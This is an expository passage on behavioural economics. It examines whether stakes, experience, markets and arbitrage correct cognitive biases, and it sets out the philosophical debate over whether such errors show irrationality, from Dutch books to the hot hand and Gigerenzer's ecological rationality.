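The economist Milton Friedman had defended this attitude in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player does not solve equations before a shot, but solving them would predict the shots very well, because a player who strayed far from the right answers would not be an expert. Friedman thought firms likewise behave as if they had calculated how to make the most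 profit, though no manager does the sums. On this view, people's bad reasoning matters little unless it spoils predictions about things like prices.

Another of Friedman's examples shows the limits of the argument. The formula for objects falling in a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, so a physicist has to find out where it applies. Economists have to do the same for the rational-choice model, which may not fit a family choosing a mortgage for the first time, since the family lacks the practice of an expert billiard player.

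Economists have given four reasons why people might behave as if they were rational: people take more care when money is at stake, they learn from experience, their errors cancel out in a large group, and those who don't make errors trade against those who do or drive them out of business. Any of these could be true without the others.

### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether errors survive higher stakes. They ran the study in Nairobi, where they could afford very large bonuses, and gave 1,236 university students problems with correct answers. Some sessions offered a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

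The problems included the bat-and-ball puzzle and a medical test question of the kind that leads people to neglect base rates. In another, students saw four cards marked 3, 8, green and brown and had to say which to turn over to check whether every even-numbered card was green on the back. The answer is 8 and brown, but many people choose 8 and green. In an easier version, students had to say which drinkers in a bar to check for being under 18.

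| Problem | Extra time with the $130 bonus | Correct with the $1.30 bonus | Change with the $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball and a similar puzzle | +35% | 38% | +10 points |
| Base rates as percentages | +47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates as counts | +52% | 25% | +8 points |
| Cards with numbers and colours | +30% | 19% | −5 points |
| Cards with drinks and ages | +28% | 59% | +3 points |

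The students clearly tried harder for the large bonus, but only their improvement on the bat-and-ball puzzles was statistically significant. Anchoring did not weaken, as a random number ten points higher raised students' estimates by about five points with either bonus. A panel of economists and Harvard students had expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter over the small one.

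Effort seems to help when a quick check exposes the mistake. Someone who tries 10 cents for the ball can see that the total is wrong, but a wrong answer to the medical question doesn't look wrong. This may also be why payment helped people who worked alone on the Linda problem.

The evidence is strongest for the abstract problems, where Enke and colleagues could rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 points. For the more familiar problems, they could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points. The students worked alone and got no feedback. Outside the experiment, a person who stood to lose a month's income could ask a friend or look up the method, so the experiment shows only that trying harder does little by itself.

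### Learning from trade

The best evidence that experience helps comes from an experiment that the economist John List ran at a sports card show in Florida and published in 2003. He gave people one of two sports souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he handed out the souvenirs at random, about half of the people should have swapped, as with the Cornell mugs. Only 7 per cent of ordinary collectors who traded fewer than six times a month did so, compared with 47 per cent of those who traded more often and about 45 per cent of professional dealers. The endowment effect had almost disappeared among experienced traders.

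People who don't mind parting with things may be more likely to become traders, which could explain the difference without any learning. List ran another experiment to separate the two explanations and concluded that experience itself played a significant part.

Dealers still made other errors, though. In another experiment, List asked some people to bid on ten good cards and others to bid on the same ten cards plus three poorer ones. Even dealers tended to bid less for the larger set, as if the poorer cards had lowered the average. List and Michael Haigh also found that professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade were more prone than students to myopic loss aversion, the tendency to turn down a good long-term investment because of the losses seen when checking it often.

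*Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) reviews several experiments in which people continued to neglect base rates after many rounds of trading. A trader who misjudges a probability learns only that the price rose or fell, which could have happened even if the judgment had been correct. A dealer who swaps cards every day gets clearer feedback and quickly learns that parting with one does no harm.

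### Golfers, investors and cab drivers

Professional golfers have years of practice, immediate feedback and large prizes. In most tournaments the lowest total score wins, so a stroke saved on any hole is worth the same. But each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need. A golfer who misses a putt for par falls below that standard, while one who misses a putt for a birdie (one stroke better than par) can still meet it.

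In a 2011 paper, Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer studied more than 2.5 million putts and found that golfers made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than par putts of similar difficulty. Prospect theory predicts this if par is the reference point, because players will concentrate harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The error is small, but it added about a stroke per tournament to the average player's score, and it persisted despite practice and prize money.

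Investors make a similar mistake with shares. In 1998, Terrance Odean published a study of 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. On days when investors sold something, they sold 14.8 per cent of the holdings that were showing a gain and 9.8 per cent of those showing a loss. Over the following year, the winners they sold beat the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points, so any expectation that the losers would do better was mistaken on average. Selling losers would also have reduced their tax bills, and they did sell losers more readily in December, just before the tax year ended.

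Under prospect theory, investors who judge a share by what they paid for it will gamble to avoid accepting a loss, but this may not be the full explanation. Markus' Academy summarises a 2023 study of professional fund managers by Klakow Akepanidtaworn, Imas and colleagues. The managers showed skill in buying, since their purchases did better than a random choice among similar shares. Their sales, however, did much worse than if they had sold another of their holdings at random, apparently because they paid less attention to selling. They tended to sell shares whose prices had moved dramatically in either direction, and among those, the ones they had held for the shortest time, which were often still earning the extra returns.

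The evidence from New York's cab drivers is much less secure. The drivers rented their cabs for a fixed fee, kept the fares and chose when to stop work. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Thaler reported that drivers tended to go home early on busy days and work late on slow ones. They suggested that drivers had a daily income target and felt falling short of it as a loss.

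Suppose a driver wants $240 a day and earns $30 an hour on Monday but $20 on Tuesday. He works 8 hours on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, and makes $480. He would make $500 for the same 20 hours if he worked 10 each day, and $520 if he worked 12 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday.

The economist Henry Farber disagreed. Camerer and colleagues had calculated hourly earnings by dividing a driver's takings by his hours. If a record overstates the hours, the day looks both long and badly paid, so such mistakes could produce the pattern on their own. Camerer and colleagues had tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. In 2005, Farber analysed other records and found that drivers' decisions to stop depended mainly on how long they had worked, not on how much they had made.

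Farber later studied a far larger data set, electronic records of trips from 2009 to 2013, and found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher. New drivers who did not were more likely to quit, and those who stayed got better at matching their hours to earnings, as defenders of the rational-choice model would expect. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô have since found that drivers are more likely to stop after unusually high earnings in the last few hours, while money earned earlier in the shift matters little. Some drivers may therefore have a reference point that moves during the day. But the original claim that drivers in general cut their hours when pay is good looks wrong.

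### When errors don't cancel

If people's errors were random, they would cancel out in the average, but market prices don't always depend on the average. In an auction, for example, the price depends on the highest bids.

Suppose five oil companies bid for a drilling site with $10 million worth of oil. Their geologists estimate its value at $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14 million, so the average estimate is correct. Each company bids 10 per cent less than its estimate to leave room for profit. The most optimistic company wins with a bid of $12.6 million and loses $2.6 million. This effect, called the winner's curse, can occur even when the estimates are unbiased.

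A rational bidder would allow for it by asking what the site is probably worth *if* its own estimate turns out to be the highest. Suppose every estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within $4 million of the true value *v*. With *n* bidders, the highest estimate will on average be

$$v+4\times\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

in millions of dollars. With two bidders, the highest estimate is too high by about $1.3 million, with five by $2.7 million and with fifteen by $3.5 million. A company should therefore be more cautious about its estimate when it has more rivals, though competition may tempt it to bid more.

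*Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) reports that engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield discovered the winner's curse when the sites they won at auction kept disappointing them. Auctioning a jar of coins reproduces it in a classroom. The average bid is well below the value of the coins, but the winner almost always pays too much. American football teams that give up other picks to choose first among new players are also usually disappointed.

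People who are likely to make mistakes could also stay out of the market. The economist Gary Becker thought that the effects of limited rationality on the economy would largely disappear because people specialise in what they do well. Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested this idea on 15 well-known errors with 2,153 people in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (2023). Each person solved a problem and then joined a group of ten, where they could bet on their answer, bid for the right to earn a bonus based on it, or vote for the group to adopt it. If people who were wrong tended to bet less, the group result would be better than the average answer.

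Groups reduced errors on average, but the improvement depended on whether people who were right were also more confident. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.39 for the gambler's fallacy and −0.13 for misunderstandings of regression to the mean. Groups greatly reduced errors about exponential growth, barely reduced base-rate neglect, and made the winner's curse worse. Overconfidence alone would not have prevented the improvement, since people who are wrong can be too confident and still bet less than those who are right.

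### How a few naive people can move a price

A few people who make mistakes can also change what everyone else does. Fehr and Tyran showed this with money illusion, the confusion of a sum of money with what it will buy. In their experiment, players in groups of four acted as firms and repeatedly set prices. Each player's earnings depended on their own price and the average price of the other three. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the amount of money in the game by two thirds, and everyone knew. If all the players had cut their prices by two thirds, none would have been worse off.

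For half the players, the best price before the change was 27, when the others averaged 15, and it earned 600 points. Afterwards the best price was 9, when the others averaged 5, and it earned 200 points. Each point was worth three times as much at the lower prices, so the two results were equally good, although 600 looks better than 200. Prices took a long time to fall, and players lost roughly half their income in the meantime. When the tables showed what the points were really worth, prices fell much faster.

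Few of the players were confused. When Fehr and Tyran replaced the other three players with computers that always chose the best price, people cut their own prices quickly, even when the tables showed points. Against other humans, suspecting that the others were naive and would keep their prices high was enough to make people do the same, because a firm that charged far less than its rivals would lose money.

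Economists call actions strategic complements if one person doing more of something gives others a reason to do more of it too, and strategic substitutes if it gives them a reason to do less. Fehr and Tyran calculated how long a group of four players would take to adjust if three simply expected last round's average price again and the fourth anticipated this. The group would need 11 rounds when prices were complements but only 2 when they were substitutes, because the fourth player would then cut their price sharply to make up for the others. If all four expected last round's average price again, adjustment would take 12 rounds in either case.

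Fehr and Tyran's *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008) reports the same contrast with real players. Prices adjusted extremely quickly when they were substitutes and very slowly when they were complements. Expectations were also more rational with substitutes, probably because wrong guesses cost players more. The same people can therefore appear more rational in one market than in another.

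### Trading against other people's mistakes

If naive investors push a share's price above its true value, well-informed investors can sell the share short by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later at a lower price. Their selling should push the price back down. Economists call this arbitrage, and it is the main reason for thinking that a few rational people can make a whole market rational.

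An experiment by Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser turned the cab problem into a market. People traded a security that paid either 500 or 50 francs, and an analyst who was right 80 per cent of the time predicted the payment. When the chance of the high payment was 15 per cent and the analyst predicted it, someone who neglected the base rate would value the security at 410 francs, while Bayes's rule gives about 235. Nobody could sell short, so traders who knew better could only sell the few securities they owned. Prices stayed much closer to the biased value. When the chance of the high payment was 85 per cent and the analyst predicted the low one, people who neglected the base rate valued the security too low. Traders who knew better had plenty of cash to buy it, and the price came much closer to the correct value.

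A few rational traders can be enough to keep prices accurate, but a market may not have them. Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt based another market on a game-show puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens a losing door from the other two. The contestant can then stay or switch. Switching wins two times in three, but 70 to 80 per cent of people stay. Kluger and Wyatt let people trade one asset that included the right to switch and another that did not, so the first was worth twice as much. Prices were usually about right if at least two of the six traders understood the puzzle, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

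Rational investors may also do better by joining in. In a 1988 experiment, Vernon Smith and colleagues let people trade an asset that paid a dividend in each of 15 periods and told them what it was worth on average. Prices typically rose far above that value before collapsing, and sometimes exceeded the maximum possible total of the remaining dividends. Someone who bought at such a price could profit only by reselling at a higher one. Professional stock traders produced bubbles as readily as students. The bubbles disappeared when the same people played for a third time, or when at least a third of the group had already been through two crashes, but real investors seldom get to replay a crash under the same conditions. Allowing short selling also made bubbles smaller and rarer.

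During the South Sea bubble of 1720, Hoare's Bank knew that shares were overpriced but bought them anyway, and it earned more in two years than in the previous twenty.

Arbitrage is risky as well. Fehr and Tyran list three dangers for an investor who sells an overpriced share short:

- Good news may arrive and raise the share's true value.
- Naive buyers may push the price even higher, so that the investor runs out of money or loses clients before it falls.
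- Other informed investors may wait, and one seller may be unable to bring the price down alone.

Arbitrage may fail to correct even an obvious pricing error. In 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give its shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share some months later, so a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. At the end of the first day of trading, Palm shares cost $95 and 3Com shares cost $82. The Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth about $145, so investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with about $10 a share in cash, at minus $63 a share.

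An investor could have borrowed about 1.5 Palm shares and sold them for $145, bought a 3Com share for $82, and later repaid the loan with the Palm shares that came with it. She would have kept $63 and still owned the 3Com share. But 3Com had sold so few Palm shares that investors could borrow hardly any, which left them almost as constrained as traders in the market where nobody could sell short.

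Thaler and Imas nevertheless accept that it is very hard to beat the stock market, and most mutual funds do worse than an index fund that buys every stock in proportion to its size. This is good evidence that mispricing is hard to exploit, but it doesn't show that prices are right.

Markets may not drive out naive people either. Fehr and Tyran point out that naive investors who take larger risks can earn higher returns on average and so survive. Shoppers face even less pressure, because few sellers know a shopper's preferences well enough to exploit circular ones, and people who shop badly remain consumers.

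### How far the classic findings hold up

Thaler and Imas reran the experiments for their 2025 book and found that the core anomalies held up. They also wrote in Chicago Booth Review that raising the stakes often makes the anomalies bigger.

In the Nairobi experiments, four errors of judgment survived a bonus a hundred times larger than usual. Performance was about the same or slightly better, so the results don't support the idea that errors grow with the stakes. Stakes matter more for some other findings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money. Enke and colleagues cite studies in which behaviour at high stakes came much closer to what selfish and rational players would do. This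 is a partial exception to Thaler and Imas's claim that no published laboratory finding they know of was overturned simply by raising the stakes, though it concerns fairness rather than mistakes.

Nobody has overturned List's finding that novice card traders cling to what they own, but an economist who applied it to dealers would be wrong. A finding can therefore replicate among people who are new to a task and still fail to predict a market run by experienced traders. Thaler and Imas say that one reason the findings replicate so well is that Thaler chose to write about large departures from the standard model in the first place. The replication rate for these findings may therefore be higher than for behavioural economics as a whole.

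## Does a systematic error show irrationality?

Many of the errors survive money, practice and trade, so they are more than laboratory slips. Calling the people who make them irrational takes a further argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The rules of logic, probability and rational choice are the right standard for judgments and decisions.
2. Experimenters apply those rules correctly to the problems they set.
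3. People break the rules in predictable ways.
4. So people are, to that extent, irrational.

The experiments directly support only the claim that people's answers depart predictably from the experimenters' rules. Critics have challenged every other part of the argument, including the inference from these departures to irrationality.

### Why obey the rules?

One reason to think it is irrational to break the rules of rational choice is that a trader can take money from anyone who does. Suppose a woman prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome, and holds a plane ticket to Oslo. A travel agent offers to swap it for a ticket to Paris for $1, then Paris for Rome for another $1, then Rome for Oslo for a third. She accepts each swap because she prefers the new ticket. She ends up with her Oslo ticket and $3 less, and the agent can start again. This is called a money pump, and it is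 the usual argument for transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

The money pump works only on someone who considers each offer without looking ahead. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can see that accepting Rome would lead her to pay for Oslo as well. She prefers Paris to Oslo, so she will pay the first dollar, keep the Paris ticket and refuse the rest. Some people who look ahead can still lose money in longer sequences of offers, but she can avoid this by refusing to trade. The money pump shows that her preferences expose her to a loss, but she may never suffer it.

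A Dutch book does the same for beliefs. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 20 per cent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. He should then consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if she is a bank teller, and $20 for one that pays $100 if she is a feminist bank teller. A bookmaker buys the first ticket from him for $10 and sells him the second for $20, leaving him $10 down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the payouts cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, he owes $100. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays. He loses at least $10 in every case.

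The philosopher Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, concedes that the Dutch book argument shows only that the man *can* lose money, not that he will. But he thinks something is wrong with the man's beliefs if a smart enough opponent could beat him, even if no such opponent exists. The argument also assumes that the man will take either side of a bet at odds that match his confidence, and many sensible people don't bet. Avoiding Dutch books doesn't make someone right either, since a woman who is 99 per cent sure that Linda is an astronaut and 1 per cent sure that she isn't is consistent even if Linda is not an astronaut.

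Vranas also cites a 1998 theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that needs no bookmaker. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent sure that it won't. One way to measure the inaccuracy of these beliefs is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the gap between each belief and the truth, and add the squares. If it rains, the total is

$$(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.6)^2=0.16+0.36=0.52$$

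and it is also 0.52 if it stays dry. Someone who is 50 per cent sure of each scores 0.50 either way, and so is closer to the truth whatever the weather. Joyce proved that, under certain conditions on how to measure accuracy, every set of beliefs that breaks the laws of probability has a rival that is more accurate however things turn out.

The accuracy argument seems better than the Dutch book argument, because people who never gamble still want accurate beliefs. It doesn't show that the mistake is large, though, and someone could reasonably decide that a mistake of 0.02 isn't worth the trouble of fixing. It also covers only beliefs, while expected utility theory depends on the independence axiom as well, which many theorists gave up after Allais. Calling people irrational is therefore much easier to justify when they break the conjunction rule than when they make Allais's choices.

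### Could everyone's intuitions be wrong?

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be irrational. In his view, we accept a rule of reasoning because it fits the intuitive judgments that ordinary people make about particular cases, and there is nothing further to appeal to. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason has to start from those same intuitions and set aside the slips. The description therefore matches the standard, so the ability can't fall short of it. He thought wrong answers must have other causes, such as distraction, ignorance of mathematics, a misleading question or an experimenter who chose the wrong rule.

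Grammar is somewhat similar. A linguist would be mistaken to claim that all native speakers of Welsh get Welsh grammar wrong, because their usage determines what Welsh grammar is.

The philosopher Stephen Stich, among others, replied that a bad rule can pass Cohen's test. Some gamblers believe that black is due after a long run of red, and would still believe it if someone spelled out the rule and all the bets that follow from it. On Cohen's account their reasoning would then be justified, which seems absurd. Similarly, when Tversky and Kahneman showed students two written arguments about Linda, about two thirds preferred the one based on resemblance.

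Cohen's side can answer that the gambler hasn't thought hard enough, since he also believes that earlier spins don't affect later ones. That is plausible, but it changes the claim. If the standard is what people would think after a great deal of reflection, experiments can easily show that their actual answers fall short of it. The comparison with grammar also fails, because Welsh speakers determine what counts as correct Welsh, but gamblers' intuitions have no effect on how a roulette wheel behaves.

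### Can a single case have a probability?

Gigerenzer's objection was mainly to how researchers used the rules. In his 1996 exchange with Kahneman and Tversky, he made two charges.

Gigerenzer's first objection was that Kahneman and Tversky applied the laws of probability to single events, although some statisticians hold that probability describes only repeated ones. On this view, the proportion of fifty-year-old Bavarian publicans who die in a year is a probability, but the chance that one particular publican will die is not. Gigerenzer cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who was dismayed to learn that his colleague Rudolf Carnap gave hypotheses mathematical probabilities. If Popper was right, no ranking of statements about Linda can break the laws of probability.

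Kahneman and Tversky replied that any given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people would call that true, and its denial a mistake, even if nobody can put a number on either chance. Kahneman and Tversky also thought it plainly wrong to be 99 per cent sure of both a statement and its opposite. They asked whether Gigerenzer would also defend the choice made by most of their participants, who had bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller rather than a bank teller, although the second bet wins whenever the first does.

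Gigerenzer answered that a sensible person may well say a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week than within a year, taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year after that week. This is a good point about how people talk, but that person is comparing two separate periods, so the judgment doesn't break the rule that a part can't be more probable than the whole.

Gigerenzer also found it odd that Kahneman and Tversky defended a standard under which most people are wrong by appealing to what most people think. He said this brought them uncomfortably close to Cohen's position. His criticism was fair, and arguments like Joyce's would have supported their standard better than public opinion did.

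Vranas thinks that much of this dispute comes from using "probability" for two things: how often something happens in a series of cases, and how confident someone is that a claim is true. A single event has no frequency, but a person can be 75 per cent confident that Linda is a bank teller, and that confidence can obey or break the laws of probability. Statisticians who dislike calling it a probability can ask people how confident they are instead. Vranas also reports that Gigerenzer's position was milder than Kahneman and Tversky supposed. Gigerenzer told him that he objected to researchers assuming a standard for single events without arguing for it, and that he was not claiming that no standard applies.

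Even if questions about the probability of single events were meaningless, people's answers would need explaining. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop compare such questions to the unfinished question "Is Linda taller than?" People should be baffled by that, and it would be astonishing if nearly everyone answered "yes".

### Rules applied without looking

Gigerenzer's second charge was that Kahneman and Tversky picked a rule first and added a story afterwards, as if the story made no difference to the right answer. A working statistician instead studies the situation before choosing a model.

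The cab problem is his best example. Tversky and Kahneman's answer of 41 per cent assumes that the witness made the same mistakes on the night of the accident as in the court's test. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum noted in 1983 that a witness who knows that most cabs are Green might say "Blue" only when he is very sure. With the same eyesight, he might recognise half the Blue cabs and mistake only one Green cab in twenty for Blue. The chance that the cab was Blue would then be

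$$\frac{0.5\times0.15}{0.5\times0.15+0.05\times0.85}=\frac{0.075}{0.1175}\approx0.64$$

In *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (2001), Gigerenzer reports that the correct answer to the cab problem can lie anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on what one assumes about the witness. So people who answered 80 per cent were not necessarily wrong.

It seems unlikely, however, that participants reached their answers by thinking about the witness's habits. Anyone reasoning that way would have had no reason to answer differently when the 85 per cent referred to accidents rather than cabs, yet the median answer dropped by 20 points. The competing answers also all come from Bayes's rule, with different numbers put into it, so the example doesn't show that it is the wrong rule to use.

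Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, makes this point with the rule against murder. The rule may hold in every situation, but before accusing someone of breaking it, one should check that the killing wasn't an accident. Similarly, a participant's degrees of confidence ought to obey the conjunction rule whatever she took "probable" to mean, but one has to know what she took it to mean before saying that she broke the rule.

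Gigerenzer's case is stronger where the question is unclear. A psychiatrist he knew used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 per cent probability of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their sexual encounters. These patients did not reason badly, but an experimenter who marked their answers against the psychiatrist's meaning would have judged them irrational.

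He also accused researchers of a double standard. Psychologists who diagnose base-rate neglect usually analyse their own data with significance tests, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, without accounting for how plausible the effect was beforehand. When he pointed this out to colleagues, most had been unaware of it, and most carried on as before. This weakens the picture of experts correcting the public, though it doesn't make base-rate neglect rational.

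### The hot hand

Basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Nearly all of them took 100 shots each, from a distance at which they were expected to make about half. They made 49 per cent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 per cent after three or more misses, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gilovich and colleagues called belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". The belief became a standard example of error, and in 1996 Kahneman and Tversky cited it as evidence that experience does not eliminate errors.

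The test had a flaw that went unnoticed for about thirty years. Gilovich and colleagues assumed that a player with no hot hand should, on average, do equally well after hits and after misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved this false, and an example with a fair coin shows why. Suppose someone tosses the coin three times, writes down every result that comes straight after a head, and works out what share of them are heads.

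| Three tosses | Results that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them give a share. The average of the six is

$$\frac{0+0+0+1+\tfrac12+1}{6}=\frac{5}{12}$$

or about 42 per cent, although the coin is fair and has no memory. The middle column contains eight results, and exactly four are heads. The average comes out too low because each sequence counts once, however many results it contributes. HHH supplies two heads and still counts no more than HTT, which supplies one tail.

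The effect shrinks in longer sequences but grows when the researcher looks for longer streaks. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50 per cent chance of going in, should appear to shoot 8 percentage points *worse* after three hits than after three misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures for each Cornell player, the average advantage after hits rose from 3 points to 13. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 professional season was 12 points. The two researchers got similar results from a test that avoids the problem by shuffling each player's hits and misses and checking how unusual the real order was.

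They found the same thing in a later study of Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each. An apparent disadvantage of 2 percentage points after hits became an advantage of about 18.

The samples were small, since 20 of the 26 Cornell players took fewer than 20 shots after three hits. Only five players individually showed a significant hot hand, although that is more than chance would normally produce. Miller and Sanjurjo also accept that fans may overestimate the hot hand or see it when it isn't there. So the correction doesn't prove that fans are good judges of streaks. But Gilovich and colleagues had called the belief itself an illusion, and the evidence they gave for that now supports the existence of a hot hand.

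Almost all the researchers and students Miller and Sanjurjo consulted shared the mistaken assumption, so someone could sell them a bad bet. The seller flips a fair coin four times and records each result that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half the recorded results are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or there are no recorded results, the seller starts again. The ticket looks worth $5, but it is worth $4, because ten of the sixteen possible sequences settle the bet and only four of those win.

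### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it seemed beforehand. For example, jurors who know that a train derailed think the evidence available before the accident pointed more strongly to a derailment than jurors who don't know the outcome think it did. Psychologists almost always treat this as an error, because what happened later can't change what the earlier evidence supported.

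The philosopher Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that hindsight bias is often rational. Jurors deciding whether a railway's staff should have foreseen a derailment rarely know everything the staff knew. Evidence usually points towards the truth, so the derailment suggests that the staff had other evidence of danger. Jurors may also be unsure how strongly the evidence they have supports a derailment, and the outcome helps them judge that.

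Suppose a juror thinks the evidence made a derailment either 10 or 30 per cent likely, and considers the two figures equally probable. Her best estimate is 20 per cent. She then learns that the train derailed, which is three times as likely if 30 per cent was the right figure. By Bayes's rule, she should now give that figure a probability of 3/4, so she shows hindsight bias without making any mistake when she raises her estimate to 3/4 × 30 + 1/4 × 10 = 25 per cent.

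One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know exactly what the evidence supported. Hedden doubts this, and adds that even if it is true, someone who isn't a perfect reasoner should still learn from the outcome. He doesn't defend a juror who goes from 20 to 60 per cent, which is much too far, or one who changes her mind to feel cleverer. But an experiment that shows only that people's estimates went up has not shown an error. The researcher also has to work out how far they should have gone up, which depends on how unsure the participants were. Hedden's argument also implies that keeping jurors ignorant of the outcome, as some legal scholars have proposed, could make their verdicts less accurate.

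### Mistakes and the people who make them

If people break a correct rule that the experimenter has applied properly, whether they are irrational depends partly on why they break it. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. Cohen treated errors of reasoning the same way, as poor performances by people whose competence was sound.

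Some errors fit this description. The large bonus in Nairobi helped students with the bat-and-ball puzzles, so at least a few of them had the ability and hadn't used it. But it didn't help with base rates expressed as percentages, so those errors don't look like carelessness. Yet many people who fail with percentages can solve the same problem with counts. They seem to have an ability that works with some kinds of information and not others, and it is hard to say whether that counts as competence. The distinction between competence and performance is also too convenient for defenders of human reason, because they can attribute any error to performance unless they say in advance what would make it go away.

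A different defence relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Nobody can keep all of their beliefs consistent. Thirty yes-or-no claims can be true or false in 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, more than a billion, and a person without shortcuts would need a probability for each. It would be silly to call someone irrational for failing to do that.

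The principle excuses people, but it doesn't make their answers correct. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees can't do any better, and is still wrong whenever the temperature is different. The principle also doesn't excuse people when they can follow the rule. For example, anyone can understand that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer compares reasoning to eyesight, in which even the best possible design would produce some illusions. Samuels and colleagues reply that the comparison is limited because teaching can improve people's reasoning, as Gigerenzer himself showed by teaching people to turn percentages into counts.

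### How far apart are the two camps?

Samuels and colleagues think that the two sides mostly agree about how rational people are. They separate each side's central claims from its more colourful ones. For example, the psychologist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini wrote that humans are "uniformly probability-blind", and Gigerenzer wrote that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality". Neither statement follows from the experiments. The central claims can both be true. One side claims that people's judgments of probability break the rules on many problems because people use heuristics, and the other claims that people follow the rules on many problems because evolution equipped them to handle information such as counts.

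They also argue that each side needs the other's claim. Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby say that people reason better with counts than with percentages, as measured by Bayes's rule. That makes sense only if people were doing something wrong with percentages. Kahneman and Tversky had reported that counts reduce the conjunction fallacy, and never said that people always rely on heuristics.

This argument is persuasive, but it settles less than it seems to because "many" is vague. Two people can agree that there are many errors and many successes and still disagree completely about which are typical of daily life. Samuels and colleagues also list disputes that remain open: whether problems like the one about engineers and lawyers have a single correct answer, whether representativeness and availability explain anything, and what probability means.

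Whether a systematic error shows irrationality also depends on what makes reasoning rational. Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, divide theories into those that require reasoning to follow certain rules and those that require it to have good results, such as true or useful beliefs. Answers to a questionnaire can show irrationality under the first kind of theory, but the second requires knowing how well a habit of thought works where people use it, which most of these experiments did not measure.

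## Ecological rationality: when simple rules do better

From the mid-1990s, Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to measure how well simple heuristics work where people use them. They call a heuristic ecologically rational when it suits its environment, and they judge this by results, such as the share of correct answers it produces. By this standard, a good heuristic can break a rule of logic or probability.

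Baseball players use a heuristic to catch high balls. Calculating where a ball will land requires knowing its speed, angle and spin, as well as the wind. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus* that a player can instead watch the ball and adjust his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, which takes him to the right spot. This works only once the ball is high in the air. No heuristic works everywhere, so Gigerenzer and Brighton ask where each one succeeds and fails.

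Gigerenzer and his colleagues don't claim that people are always rational. In *We favor formal models of heuristics rather than lists of loose dichotomies*, Marewski, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer were surprised that two critics had taken them to mean that heuristics never go wrong, since they had published the error rates. People usually explain heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a thorough calculation, even when the calculation takes no effort.

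### Deciding on one clue

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a heuristic called take-the-best for guessing which of two things is larger. It relies on yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. A clue's validity is how often it is right when it applies to only one of the two. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with a team was larger in 87 per cent of the pairs where the other had none. The steps are:

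1. If only one city is familiar, choose it. If neither is, guess.
2. If both are familiar, check the clue with the highest validity.
3. If only one city is known to have the feature, choose that city and stop.
4. Otherwise, move to the next clue. If there are none left, guess.

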